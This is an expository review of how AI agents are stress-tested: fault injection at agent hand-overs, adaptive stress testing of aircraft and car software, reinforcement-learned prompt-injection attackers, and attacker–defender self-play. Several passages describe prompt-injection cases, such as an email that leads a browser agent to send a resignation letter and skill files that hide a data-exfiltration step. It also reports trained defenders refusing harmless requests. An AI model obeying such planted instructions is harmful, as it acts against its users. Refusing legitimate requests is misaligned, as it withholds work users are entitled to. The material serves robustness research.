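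Recorded incidents supply fault combinations that are known to occur. The tester uses an outage log to list which calls failed, in what order and for how long, then makes the same calls fail in the test. This reproduces the effects of a common cause even if nobody ever identified it. The cause itself is hard to infer from logs, though. *When Messages Go Wrong* includes 3,600 runs with faults in the lower layers of the network. A fixed delay reached the agents as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in 41.7%, and timeouts also resulted from lost packets, broken connections and several other faults. Reproducing the symptoms the agent encountered is therefore safer than guessing their cause. The tester also has to decide what to return when a new version of the agent calls a service that the old version didn't use during the outage.

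### AgentChaos

AgentChaos combines a full grid of simple faults with a few scenarios chosen by hand, for a total of 65 configurations. The grid applies each of six fault types to either the text of the language model's reply or its tool calls, on four schedules ranging from a single occurrence to every call, which makes 48 configurations. Nine more vary the position of a fault, and the other eight are called compound scenarios.

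AgentChaos tested five agent systems and four language models, measuring the drop in pass@1, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. The drops are in percentage points because the paper defines them as one percentage minus another, though it sometimes prints them with a percent sign. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the average drop with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 48.61 points for MapCoder, a pipeline of planning, coding and debugging agents. Three systems with other designs lost between 18.48 and 24.20 points.

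The largest reported drops were 62.39 points when every call was faulty, 83.87 for one early fault in a pipeline, and 86.36 for a compound scenario. A single early fault is unlikely to do more harm than the same fault on every call, so these maxima probably average over different sets of faults. They do not show that combined faults do more harm than each fault alone. The compound scenarios would be a weak test of that anyway, because none of the eight combines unrelated faults. Five change the reply in only one way, such as replacing it with an error page. The other three imitate a single incident, such as a reply that is cut off and marked as having reached its length limit.

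AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* also states that the ranking of the systems was identical with all four models, but its own HumanEval figures contradict this. MapCoder always lost the most, but EvoMAC lost the least of the four systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with each of the other models. The data support only the conclusion that MapCoder is fragile.

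Agent systems often noticed server errors and timeouts and tried again, but they tended to accept silent faults, such as truncated and empty replies, as valid. Truncation kept only 30% of the reply. A plan cut to that length still looks like a plan, so the coding agent implements the part it received, and the debugging agent has no complete plan to compare it with. Truncation did the most harm of the six fault types, yet the diagnostic methods that AgentChaos tested identified it with only 4.3% accuracy.

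According to IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* code repository, the evaluation leaves out runs in which the fault never occurred. The clean results should then leave out the same tasks, because a fault on the fifth call can occur only in runs that reach a fifth call, and those may well be the harder tasks.

### Testing every hand-over

When several agents share a job, each hand-over between them is a place where a fault can enter. Suppose one agent plans the trip, another searches for flights and a third pays. *When Messages Go Wrong* distinguishes requests for action, results that come back from tools, and evidence that one agent passes to another for a decision. It also sorts the symptoms that a receiving agent can meet into seven families. Together these give the tester a grid to fill. For the hand-over in which the search agent passes a fare of 180 euros to the payment agent, the column might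 look like this:

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Late | The fare arrives after the seat hold has expired |
| Missing | The fare never arrives |
| Changed meaning | The message gives the fare as 108 euros |
| Incomplete | The message leaves out the baggage fee |
| Repeated | The fare arrives twice |
| Out of date | The message contains yesterday's fare |
| Wrong format | The price is in a field with an unexpected name |

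With three hand-overs, the grid has 21 cells. Jia and colleagues list 15 finer-grained fault types, including faults inside an agent as well as between agents. The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues records each injected fault on the log entry of the message or model call it affected, so the tester can see which cells a set of runs has filled.

Alongside that grid of injected faults, a tester can use a taxonomy to classify the failures that result. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies each failure by its type, its source, the stage of the work, and the capability involved, such as planning or using tools. It keeps these separate because similar symptoms can have different causes. For example, a failed tool call may come from a wrong argument, an unavailable service, or a garbled reply that the agent did not check. If 21 kinds of fault never produce a planning failure, the agent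 may plan well, or the faults may never have tested its planning. The tester should check the logs before deciding which explanation is right.

*When Messages Go Wrong* injected 15,882 faults at hand-overs, across 100 tasks, three workflows and three models, and 80.2% of those runs failed. The workflow with a second path for evidence succeeded in 53.0% of faulty runs, and the other two in 3.3% and 3.2%. Part of that gap comes from the design, because the second path carried a copy made before the fault was injected. The pass rule was also strict, and one run with a correct final answer counted as a failure because three required pieces of evidence were missing.

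The most worrying failures were silent, meaning they gave no immediate signal. They made up 20.7% of the 8,335 failures with complete records. The silent share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, and zero when evidence never arrived or missed its deadline.

Agents often recovered from losing a tool's result if they later received another one. In the logs for one group of web administration tasks, 110 runs lost a tool's result. The agents later received another result in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later result failed. A tester could therefore start with hand-overs where lost information cannot be obtained again, such as the last message before the agent pays.

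Severity also varied between tasks. In the two-path workflow, evidence with a changed meaning caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software-repair runs. Incomplete evidence caused failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software-repair runs. Results from a grid of shopping tasks are therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would handle code.

### Finding out which fault was responsible

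Picking the most likely cause from the log of a failed run is unreliable when the run had several faults, and Zhang and colleagues show that it is unreliable even with one. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, runs five applications on five inputs each, once under each of ten types of fault and once without a fault, for a total of 275 runs. They removed all signs of the injection from the logs and gave them to five language models to diagnose.

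The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the type of fault in 24.8% of faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing. It identified both the type and the location in 22%. Its top three guesses included the right answer in 24 of 25 runs where a tool failed openly, but in only 1 of 25 where the fault disabled a safety check. Also showing the models a clean run on the same input helped with some faults. It raised one smaller model's detection of oversized replies by 55 percentage points, but no model got better at identifying the disabled check. The other four models were small open ones, so stronger models might do better.

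With two faults in a run, a controlled comparison is more dependable than reading the log. The tester runs the same trips under four conditions. Suppose the results for the booking agent are as follows:

| Condition | Successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| No fault | 95 |
| Payment reply lost | 90 |
| Payment-status page out of date | 93 |
| Both | 40 |

The interaction is the part of the damage that the separate faults do not account for:

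interaction = drop with both − drop with the first alone − drop with the second alone

The interaction between the two faults is 55 − 5 − 2 = 48 percentage points. The agent can cope with a lost reply because it checks the status page, and with an outdated status page because it rarely needs the page, but it cannot cope with both faults at once. With 100 runs per condition, the margin of error on the interaction is about ±13 points, so 48 points is distinguishable from zero, but 10 would not be.

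The calculation can mislead if one fault alone causes nearly every run to fail. If the lost reply already made the agent fail 95 times in 100, the second fault could add at most 5 more failures, and the calculated interaction would be near zero or negative. The tester would then have to use a milder version of the first fault.

Testing every combination of faults requires eight conditions for three faults and 1,024 for ten. For larger combinations, it takes fewer tests to start from the combination that failed and remove one fault at a time. After each removal, the tester runs the agent repeatedly. If it still fails about as often, the tester leaves that fault out, and otherwise puts it back. Every fault left in the final set contributes to the failure.

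The same discipline applies to safeguards. In one comparison, Xu removed four related features of the software's action record at once. The software then lost track of the completed action in all 170 trials, compared with none in the full version. As Xu acknowledges, that result cannot show which of the four features mattered. In another comparison, Xu disabled only the step that queries the target after an interruption to find out what happened. No action was duplicated, but in all 199 completed trials with a lost or delayed reply, the software could not determine whether the action had taken effect. This result can be attributed to the missing step. It also shows that the booking agent cannot rely on a key that prevents a second charge to determine whether the customer has a ticket.

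Sometimes the failure comes entirely from the software around the agent. Li also tested automatic retries that the model never sees. The share of runs that performed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the connecting software resent the request before the model saw any error. A tester who looked only at the duplicate charge would have wrongly blamed the model.

A run may fail even when there is no fault to find. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with 1,500 euros to spend, which saves time by booking a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed. The agent then notices that it is over budget and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn of the same problem in multi-agent systems, where outputs that are valid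 separately may conflict when combined. Removing injected faults one by one would not explain the wasted 900 euros. The clean control run would reveal the problem if its oracle checked what the customer spent as well as whether each booking succeeded.

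## How an adversarial test generator is trained

A tester who knows the booking agent can guess that a lost payment reply and an out-of-date status page will do more harm together than separately, but a learned adversary has to discover such combinations, usually through reinforcement learning. It disturbs the component, receives a score based on how the run went, and changes its behaviour to score higher next time.

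### Test generation as reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a learner uses a rule, called the policy, to choose an action in each situation, called a state. After acting, it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return, which is the total reward over a run. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, apart from chance, the problem is a Markov decision process.

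In a stress test, the learner is the adversary, and the component under test is part of the world it acts on:

| Term | Testing a car at a crosswalk | Testing the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds of the car and a pedestrian | The agent's task and the text written so far |
| Action | Move the pedestrian or add noise to the car's sensors | Add the next word to a hotel review |
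| Policy | A neural network that chooses the next disturbance | A language model that writes the review |
| Reward | High for a collision, lower the further apart they end up | 1 if the agent does what the attacker wants, otherwise 0 |

The adversary only needs to run the component and see the outcome, so it can be trained without access to the component's code or weights. The tester controls the adversary mainly through the reward, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns it. For example, an adversary rewarded only for collisions may put a pedestrian in front of the car too late for any driver to avoid hitting them.

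### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, which dates from 2015, looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the full method in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They note that failures are almost always possible in domains such as driving, since an oncoming car can swerve across the line at the last moment. Knowing that a crash can happen is therefore not very informative, and the developer also needs to know how unusual the circumstances must be.

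The tester supplies a simulator, a definition of failure, and a probability model of the disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or other people's movements. Let sₜ be the state of the simulation at step t and xₜ the disturbance at that step. The method chooses the disturbances that

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), subject to the run ending in a failure

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas this is a product with a condition attached. Lee and colleagues convert one into the other with a reward that has three cases:

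- At each step before the end, the adversary receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is close to zero for an ordinary disturbance and strongly negative for a rare one.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses points in proportion to the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest return. The miss distance helps early in training, when no run fails, because the adversary can use it to compare two harmless runs and find which came closer to failure.

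Suppose a simulated car can hit a pedestrian in two ways. In the first, the sensors lose sight of the pedestrian at the worst moment, which has a probability of one in a million. The second requires three mild disturbances, each with a probability of one in ten: the pedestrian hesitates, the pedestrian then speeds up, and the car slightly misjudges the distance. For simplicity, assume that everything else in these runs is certain, that a crash earns a bonus of 0, and that a run without a crash loses 100 points.

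| Run | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare disturbance, crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | −13.8 |
| Three mild disturbances, crash | 1 in 1,000 | −2.3 − 2.3 − 2.3 = −6.9 | −6.9 |
| Ordinary run, no crash | Nearly 1 | About 0 | About −100 |

The method returns the crash with three mild disturbances, which is a thousand times more likely than the other crash. A search for the crash with the fewest disturbances would have returned the less likely one. The penalty for a run without a crash must also be large enough. If it were only 5 points, such a run would score higher than either crash, and the adversary would learn not to disturb the car.

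Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. This bound holds only for individual paths. Suppose a third kind of crash can happen in 5,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of one in a million. Together they have a probability of 1 in 200, five times that of the crash the method returned, but the method would still rank them all below that crash because it scores each path separately. The bound also fails if the search returns a path that is the most likely only among similar paths, which Koren and colleagues acknowledge can happen.

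### Searching with random seeds

The simulator needs three functions. The first resets it to the start of the scenario. The second applies a disturbance, advances time by one step, and returns how likely the disturbance was, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the run is to failure. The third checks whether the run is over.

Lee and colleagues wanted to test aircraft software that they had only as a compiled program, and they could neither read nor set its internal memory. They therefore had the adversary choose random seeds instead of disturbances. The simulator uses each seed to draw a disturbance from its usual probability model, and the adversary can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

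To choose the seeds, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences it has tried:

1. Starting from the beginning of the scenario, follow the tree by choosing a promising seed at each step.
2. Occasionally try a new seed instead of a known one.
3. On reaching a sequence that is not in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Use the return of the whole run to update the estimates for every choice along the path, and keep the run if it is the best so far.

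In the first step, the search picks the seed a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average return after choosing seed a at point s, N(s) is the number of visits to that point, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search chose a there. The second term is large for rarely tried seeds, which stops the search from committing to an early lucky result. A separate rule limits how many new seeds the search may try at each point. With the settings for the aircraft tests, a point visited 100 times could have about 25 seeds, so the search had to revisit some of them and could form better estimates.

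### The aircraft collision-avoidance tests

The software was a prototype of ACAS X, which was being developed to replace TCAS. It warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their altitude. Lee and colleagues counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots followed every instruction perfectly, but waited five seconds before following the first one. The adversary controlled the rest of their flying, within a statistical model based on radar records of US airspace.

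The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 simulated runs for each encounter. In one, the aircraft swapped altitudes during the five-second delay, so the pilot told to climb was now below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some of these happened because the systems coordinated by exchanging messages in pairs, so all three aircraft could be told to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

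These percentages measure how often the search succeeded. They are far higher than the risk to passengers because the two-aircraft encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble, and the adversary then made them more dangerous. The other 82 two-aircraft encounters do not prove the software safe either. Lee and colleagues also report a likelihood for each path, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude swap. This is a probability density, so it is useful for ranking paths but does not give the chance that the event will happen.

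Random sampling from the same model found no near-collisions in the same computing time. The comparison is fair because it counts the time the tree search spends on its own calculations. It doesn't show that the search found the failures that matter most, because that depends on the probability model. For example, some near-collisions needed a pilot to climb or descend suddenly and violently towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues think these cases are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator didn't include.

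The method can also compare two versions of a component. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators on the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewarded the adversary when ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. In 28 paths only ACAS X had a near-collision, and when they reversed the roles, they found 39 paths where only TCAS did. Paths from the same encounter may be close variants, so the number of encounters is probably a better guide. The ACAS X paths came from 10 encounters and the TCAS paths from 22. Both counts favour ACAS X, as do much larger random simulations.

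### A policy or a fresh search

The tree search in the aircraft tests produced a list of seeds for one encounter. Unlike a trained policy, those seeds don't help with the next encounter, because a seed is an arbitrary number and similar seeds do not produce similar disturbances.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, compared the two approaches on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The starting conditions had five dimensions: the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's speed, and two coordinates for the pedestrian's position. They split each range in half, giving 2⁵ = 32 regions, and ran the tree search from the centre of each. They did the same with two kinds of neural network, training a new one for every region. They also trained a single network on starting conditions from the whole space. This network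 received the starting conditions and its previous action as input, and had an internal memory of the run so far.

| Test generator | Regions with a collision, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Tree search, rerun for each region | 21 |
| Network without memory, retrained for each region | 29 |
| Network with memory, retrained for each region | 30 |
| Single policy, same 32 starting points | 25 |
| Single policy, best of many starting points in each region | 32 |

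The policy had many chances in each region, so its perfect score in the last row is not comparable with the other scores. From the same starting points, it found more collisions than tree search but fewer than the retrained networks. Its collisions were more plausible, with an average penalty for unlikely behaviour of 148, compared with 193 for tree search and at least 230 for the retrained networks, although each average covers only the collisions that method found.

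A generator works as a trained policy if it can produce a useful test for a new case without another round of trial and error, whether or not it contains a neural network. The retrained networks were used as searches, since each new starting point required another round. If a search takes 2,000 runs per case and training a policy takes 100,000, training takes fewer runs than searching once there are more than 50 cases, provided the policy works about as well. For a handful of cases, or a component that changes every week, searching again may be simpler.

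### When every attack fails

An adversary that writes text is usually a language model, and each of its actions adds a token, which is a word or part of one. It receives a reward only when the text is complete and the component has responded. Many recent attackers learn through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from 2024. For each task, the attacker writes a group of attempts, and training compares them with one another. Earlier methods trained a second model to predict the expected reward, which takes a lot of computation. GRPO uses the group's rewards instead, as *PISmith* (2026) explains.

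Each attempt receives an advantage, which determines whether training makes that text more or less likely in future:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.33. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33 ≈ +2.65, and each failure has −0.125 / 0.33 ≈ −0.38. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others slightly less likely, and it limits how far one update can move the policy.

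If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to learn from. *RePO* (2025) notes that the same happens when all of them succeed. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the probability that a group of K attempts contains both outcomes, where s is the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

If each of a group's eight attempts has a 10% chance of success, 57% of groups are informative. The share falls to 7.7% at a 1% chance and to 0.8% at 0.1%. This sparse-reward problem gets worse as components become more robust. When Yin and colleagues trained a small language model directly against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, the small model's attacks never succeeded in the final test.

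An adversary can learn from a near miss between aircraft because the miss distance shows how close it came, but text has no obvious equivalent measure. If the booking agent ignores two hotel reviews, it may be impossible to tell from its behaviour which one came closer to misleading it.

### Partial credit, comparisons and easier targets

One remedy is to give failed attempts partial credit. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers to make a model produce harmful content. Another language model graded each reply from 0 to 1 for how fully it met the attacker's aim. The attacker's message received a second grade for staying on the objective and following the assigned strategy. One attacker, a reasoning model, initially failed on all the held-out harmful requests, partly because it refused to play the role. After training, it succeeded on 79.1%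 of them against GPT-4.1. This attacker also received a third grade for committing to the role in its private reasoning, so the result does not show how much each grade contributed.

Partial credit makes the attacker's training depend heavily on the grader. If seven attempts score 0 and one scores 0.02, the GRPO formula gives them advantages of about −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if the last had succeeded, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. This is useful if the 0.02 reflects real progress, but if it is grading noise, training pushes the attacker just as hard in a random direction. Attackers can also earn credit for the wrong thing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some attackers answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the other model to answer it, so they added a rule that scored such messages zero.

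Another remedy is to compare each attempt with the best one so far. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) ask a language model which of the two is more likely to work and use its confidence as part of the reward, so even failed attempts receive different scores. Their system, AutoInject, normally trains a new policy for each combination of user task and attacker's goal. This makes it closer to a search, although some of the text it produces also works elsewhere.

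The tester can also start with easier targets. Yin and colleagues train one attacker against a series of increasingly robust models, starting each stage with the attacker from the previous one. They tested the trained attacker on 560 prompt-injection cases, allowed ten attempts per case and counted a case as a success if any attempt worked. GPT-5.6-Terra was the more robust of their two main targets.

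| Training sequence | Final target | Cases with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | Luna | 87.5% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | Terra | 45.0% |

An attacker that has learned to beat GPT-4o-mini still fails against Luna almost every time, so an easy first target is not enough. Before each stage, Yin and colleagues run a quick check in which they freeze the attacker, measure its success rate against the candidate targets, and choose the most robust one it can sometimes beat. If it can't beat any of them, the tester needs an easier intermediate target. The difficulty of the next target matters more than the number of stages. An earlier method, RL-Hammer, trains against a weak and a strong model at the same time, and it also scored 0%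 against both Luna and Terra.

The finished attacker was a policy trained only on software-repository tasks, but it also succeeded against Terra in 31.7% of shopping cases. Without further training, it succeeded in 21.8% to 95.4% of cases against six models it had never attacked. More training raised its success rate against one of them, Muse-Spark-1.2, from 35.5% to 82.3%. A tester with such an attacker can therefore skip the easy training stages when a new model comes out, as long as the attacker still succeeds occasionally.

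The rewards in these text attacks have no equivalent of the log-likelihood term in adaptive stress testing. Many versions of GRPO penalise the attacker for moving too far from the language model it started as, but that only keeps its writing similar to that model's and does not ensure that a real opponent would be likely to send the attack.

### Training attacker and defender together

So far the component has stayed fixed while the adversary learned. In self-play, both learn at once, and each improvement on one side gives the other a harder opponent. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, present Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both roles:

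1. The model receives a request from a dataset, which may be harmful or harmless.
2. As attacker, it rewrites the request. A harmful request should look more innocent, and a harmless one more suspicious.
3. As defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
4. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
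5. The defender gains points for safe answers and for refusing only harmful requests, and the attacker loses the same number.
6. Training updates the shared model from both sides of the exchange.

The attacker also gains points for preserving the intent of the original request. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The defender can always refuse, which scores 0, so its average score at equilibrium cannot be below 0. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could do better by always sending that prompt, and the game would not be at equilibrium. However, "safe" only means a score of at least 0 from the judge model, which can be wrong.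 Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and a model that refuses every request would satisfy the theorem.

For the experiments, Liu and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training. They compared self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks, and ran each method with and without additional fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. WildJailbreak, one of their benchmarks, contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful:

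| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Defender alone | 69.5% | 94.4% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 91.8% |
| Defender alone, with fine-tuning | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Self-play, with fine-tuning | 24.0% | 80.6% |

The headline improvement of 65.5% matches the drop in the success rate of harmful requests from 69.5% to 24.0%, which combines the effects of self-play and fine-tuning. Among fine-tuned models, self-play lowers the rate from 43.2% to 24.0%, a reduction of 44%. Without fine-tuning, the reduction is 23%. Self-play also made the model refuse more harmless requests in both comparisons, so some of the added safety may be due to caution. This caution was more extreme in a variant without private reasoning, where only 6.2% of harmful requests succeeded but the model answered just 47.0% of harmless ones.

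These figures describe the defender, but a tester mainly wants the attacker. The best evidence about the attacker concerns variety. Attacks from self-play were 21.8% more diverse in meaning than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which increasingly reused a few patterns. The fixed-defender attacker also kept the intent of the original request only about half the time, so part of its high success rate came from changing the task. However, training the defender too does not guarantee variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained both sides and still saw their attacker settle on a few approaches, and Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, switched to many defenders after seeing the same problem with one.

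The sparse-reward problem can return in self-play if the two sides are badly matched. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when the attacker and defender both started untrained, the defender dominated, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, so they first trained the attacker alone. Defenders that then trained against this attacker complied with 21.8% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests on average, compared with 32.1% when the attacker had no head start. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each version had only three training runs and results varied widely between them.

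Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory, but it can make the attacker less useful for testing. Liu and colleagues noticed that as their model became safer, it sometimes refused to write attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) both use two separate models. The latter recommends restricting access to the trained attacker and reusing it to stress-test other models.

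## Do learned adversaries find more failures than hand-written tests?

Training an adversary usually costs far more than writing a failure script, so developers need a reason to prefer it. The usual argument has three premises:

1. Harmful inputs are too rare and too varied for people to list by hand.
2. Fixed tests go stale, because developers train their models until the models pass them.
3. For the same effort, a test generator that adapts to the component finds more failures than a fixed set of tests.

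If the first two premises are true, testers need something better than an old list of tests, but people could write new tests instead of training a model. The case for learned adversaries therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which is also the hardest to check because effort can mean attempts, computing time, money or hours of human work.

### Rare and varied inputs

Harmful inputs are not necessarily rare just because there are too many possible inputs to list. AutoInject, the system by Chen and colleagues that compares each attack with the best one so far, writes attack strings of up to 30 tokens. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, there are roughly 10¹⁵⁵ strings of that length. If one in ten worked, a tester would still need only about ten guesses to find one.

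*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) provides some early evidence that harmful inputs can be rare. Its tool, DriveFI, uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables in the driving software affect one another, to predict which faults would leave the car too little room to stop. DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. It selects from known kinds of fault and, unlike adversaries trained with reinforcement learning, does not learn by trial and error. Its success suggests that when and where a fault is injected can matter more than how many faults are injected. However, the comparison was with random injection, and an experienced engineer might also have guessed that a wrong distance reading is most dangerous when the car ahead brakes.

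For text, the main evidence comes from OpenAI, which trains such adversaries. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning against the company's browser agent. The agent may read emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and any web page, all of which can contain attacks. In one example, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

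OpenAI also reports that the attacker found strategies that did not appear in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This supports the first premise, but the company did not say how many strategies were new or how long people had searched. The attacker also had an advantage over outsiders because it could read the agent's private reasoning.

Hand-written attacks can still cause failures reliably. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested coding agents with malicious skill files, which are documents of instructions and commands that an agent loads before it starts work. The best attack used a long checklist of routine tasks to hide a step that sent out private data. It succeeded in all 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another hand-written attack succeeded in 79 of 100 runs with GPT-5.4. Averaged over all the methods tested on each model,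 the success rates were 33.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% for GPT-5.4.

Names such as "claude_v35" suggest that these attacks came from a long series of versions. If so, much of their success may come from trial and error by people. They still count as hand-written, because no program optimised them.

Accidental faults don't have to be rare or exotic to cause failures, either. Kaynar and colleagues chose nine types of fault by hand, and all four of their agents stated wrong answers as fact in some of the runs with these faults. The first premise is therefore true of some components and some kinds of input, but a tester can't assume it before trying the obvious tests.

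### Tests that go stale

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which failed so often on coding tasks, resisted hand-written attacks in a browser. Saban built eight simulated websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service, with 24 tasks that each took several steps. He based the attacks on descriptions in earlier papers, which reported headline success rates of 42% to 98%, mostly against older models. The two models resisted all 140 attacks in the main comparison, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 2.6%. Saban excluded one banking task from this comparison because its correct answer changed during the experiment. With that task included, 2 of 158 attacks succeeded.

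Saban also varied the instructions given to Sonnet 4.6. The attacks still failed when he told the agent to follow any instructions it saw on a page. He concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training, which is plausible. He also cites Anthropic's browser tests, in which the success rate of attacks fell from 49.36% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6.

If old attacks all fail against a model, it may have become robust in general, or it may have learned to recognise familiar kinds of attack. Testers can find out which by changing the attacks in response to the defence.

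Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, the researchers chose whichever method seemed most promising, including reinforcement learning, other automated searches and human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence and a similar one, but an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

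These results show that fixed tests can badly overstate a model's robustness, but not that the remedy has to be a learned adversary. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 people together succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. AutoInject succeeded on seven of 32 difficult combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Of six hand-written templates, one worked once and the other five never worked.

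Attacks written by a model also become less effective once developers train on them. An early version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, learned to imitate the agent's reasoning, so the agent treated the attacker's instructions as its own earlier decisions. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (2026), such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

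The attacker can also become less useful. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and Wallace and colleagues then found that GPT-Red succeeded against that model less than 4% of the time in scenarios kept out of training. This is good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it resists other attackers. In *Climbing the Hill*, for example, the attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained in stages still beat GPT-5.6-Luna in most cases and GPT-5.6-Terra in almost half, although on different tasks and with ten attempts per case.

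People can also renew tests. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which participants attack current models for prize money. They argue that "static benchmarks become obsolete quickly". For example, GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks from the first round when Wallace and colleagues reran them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models, and it had run six times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

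Staleness matters much less for accidental faults than for attacks. If developers train the booking agent to handle a lost payment reply, the next real one will probably resemble those in the tests, so the training has solved a real problem. A fraudster, however, will write a different message when the first stops working. The second premise therefore holds for attacks, but both people and learned adversaries can supply the new tests, and both have to keep doing so.

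### Counting the tries

An attacker who can try again has a large advantage over one who can't. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. If a paper reports 64% for a new method and 2% for an old one, the only difference may be that the new method had more tries.

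The formula gives the largest increase that repeated tries could produce from a given average. In practice, some tasks are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so extra tries help less. In *PISmith*, a trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 24% of single tries on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Ten independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once in 94% of cases, but the measured figure was 38%.

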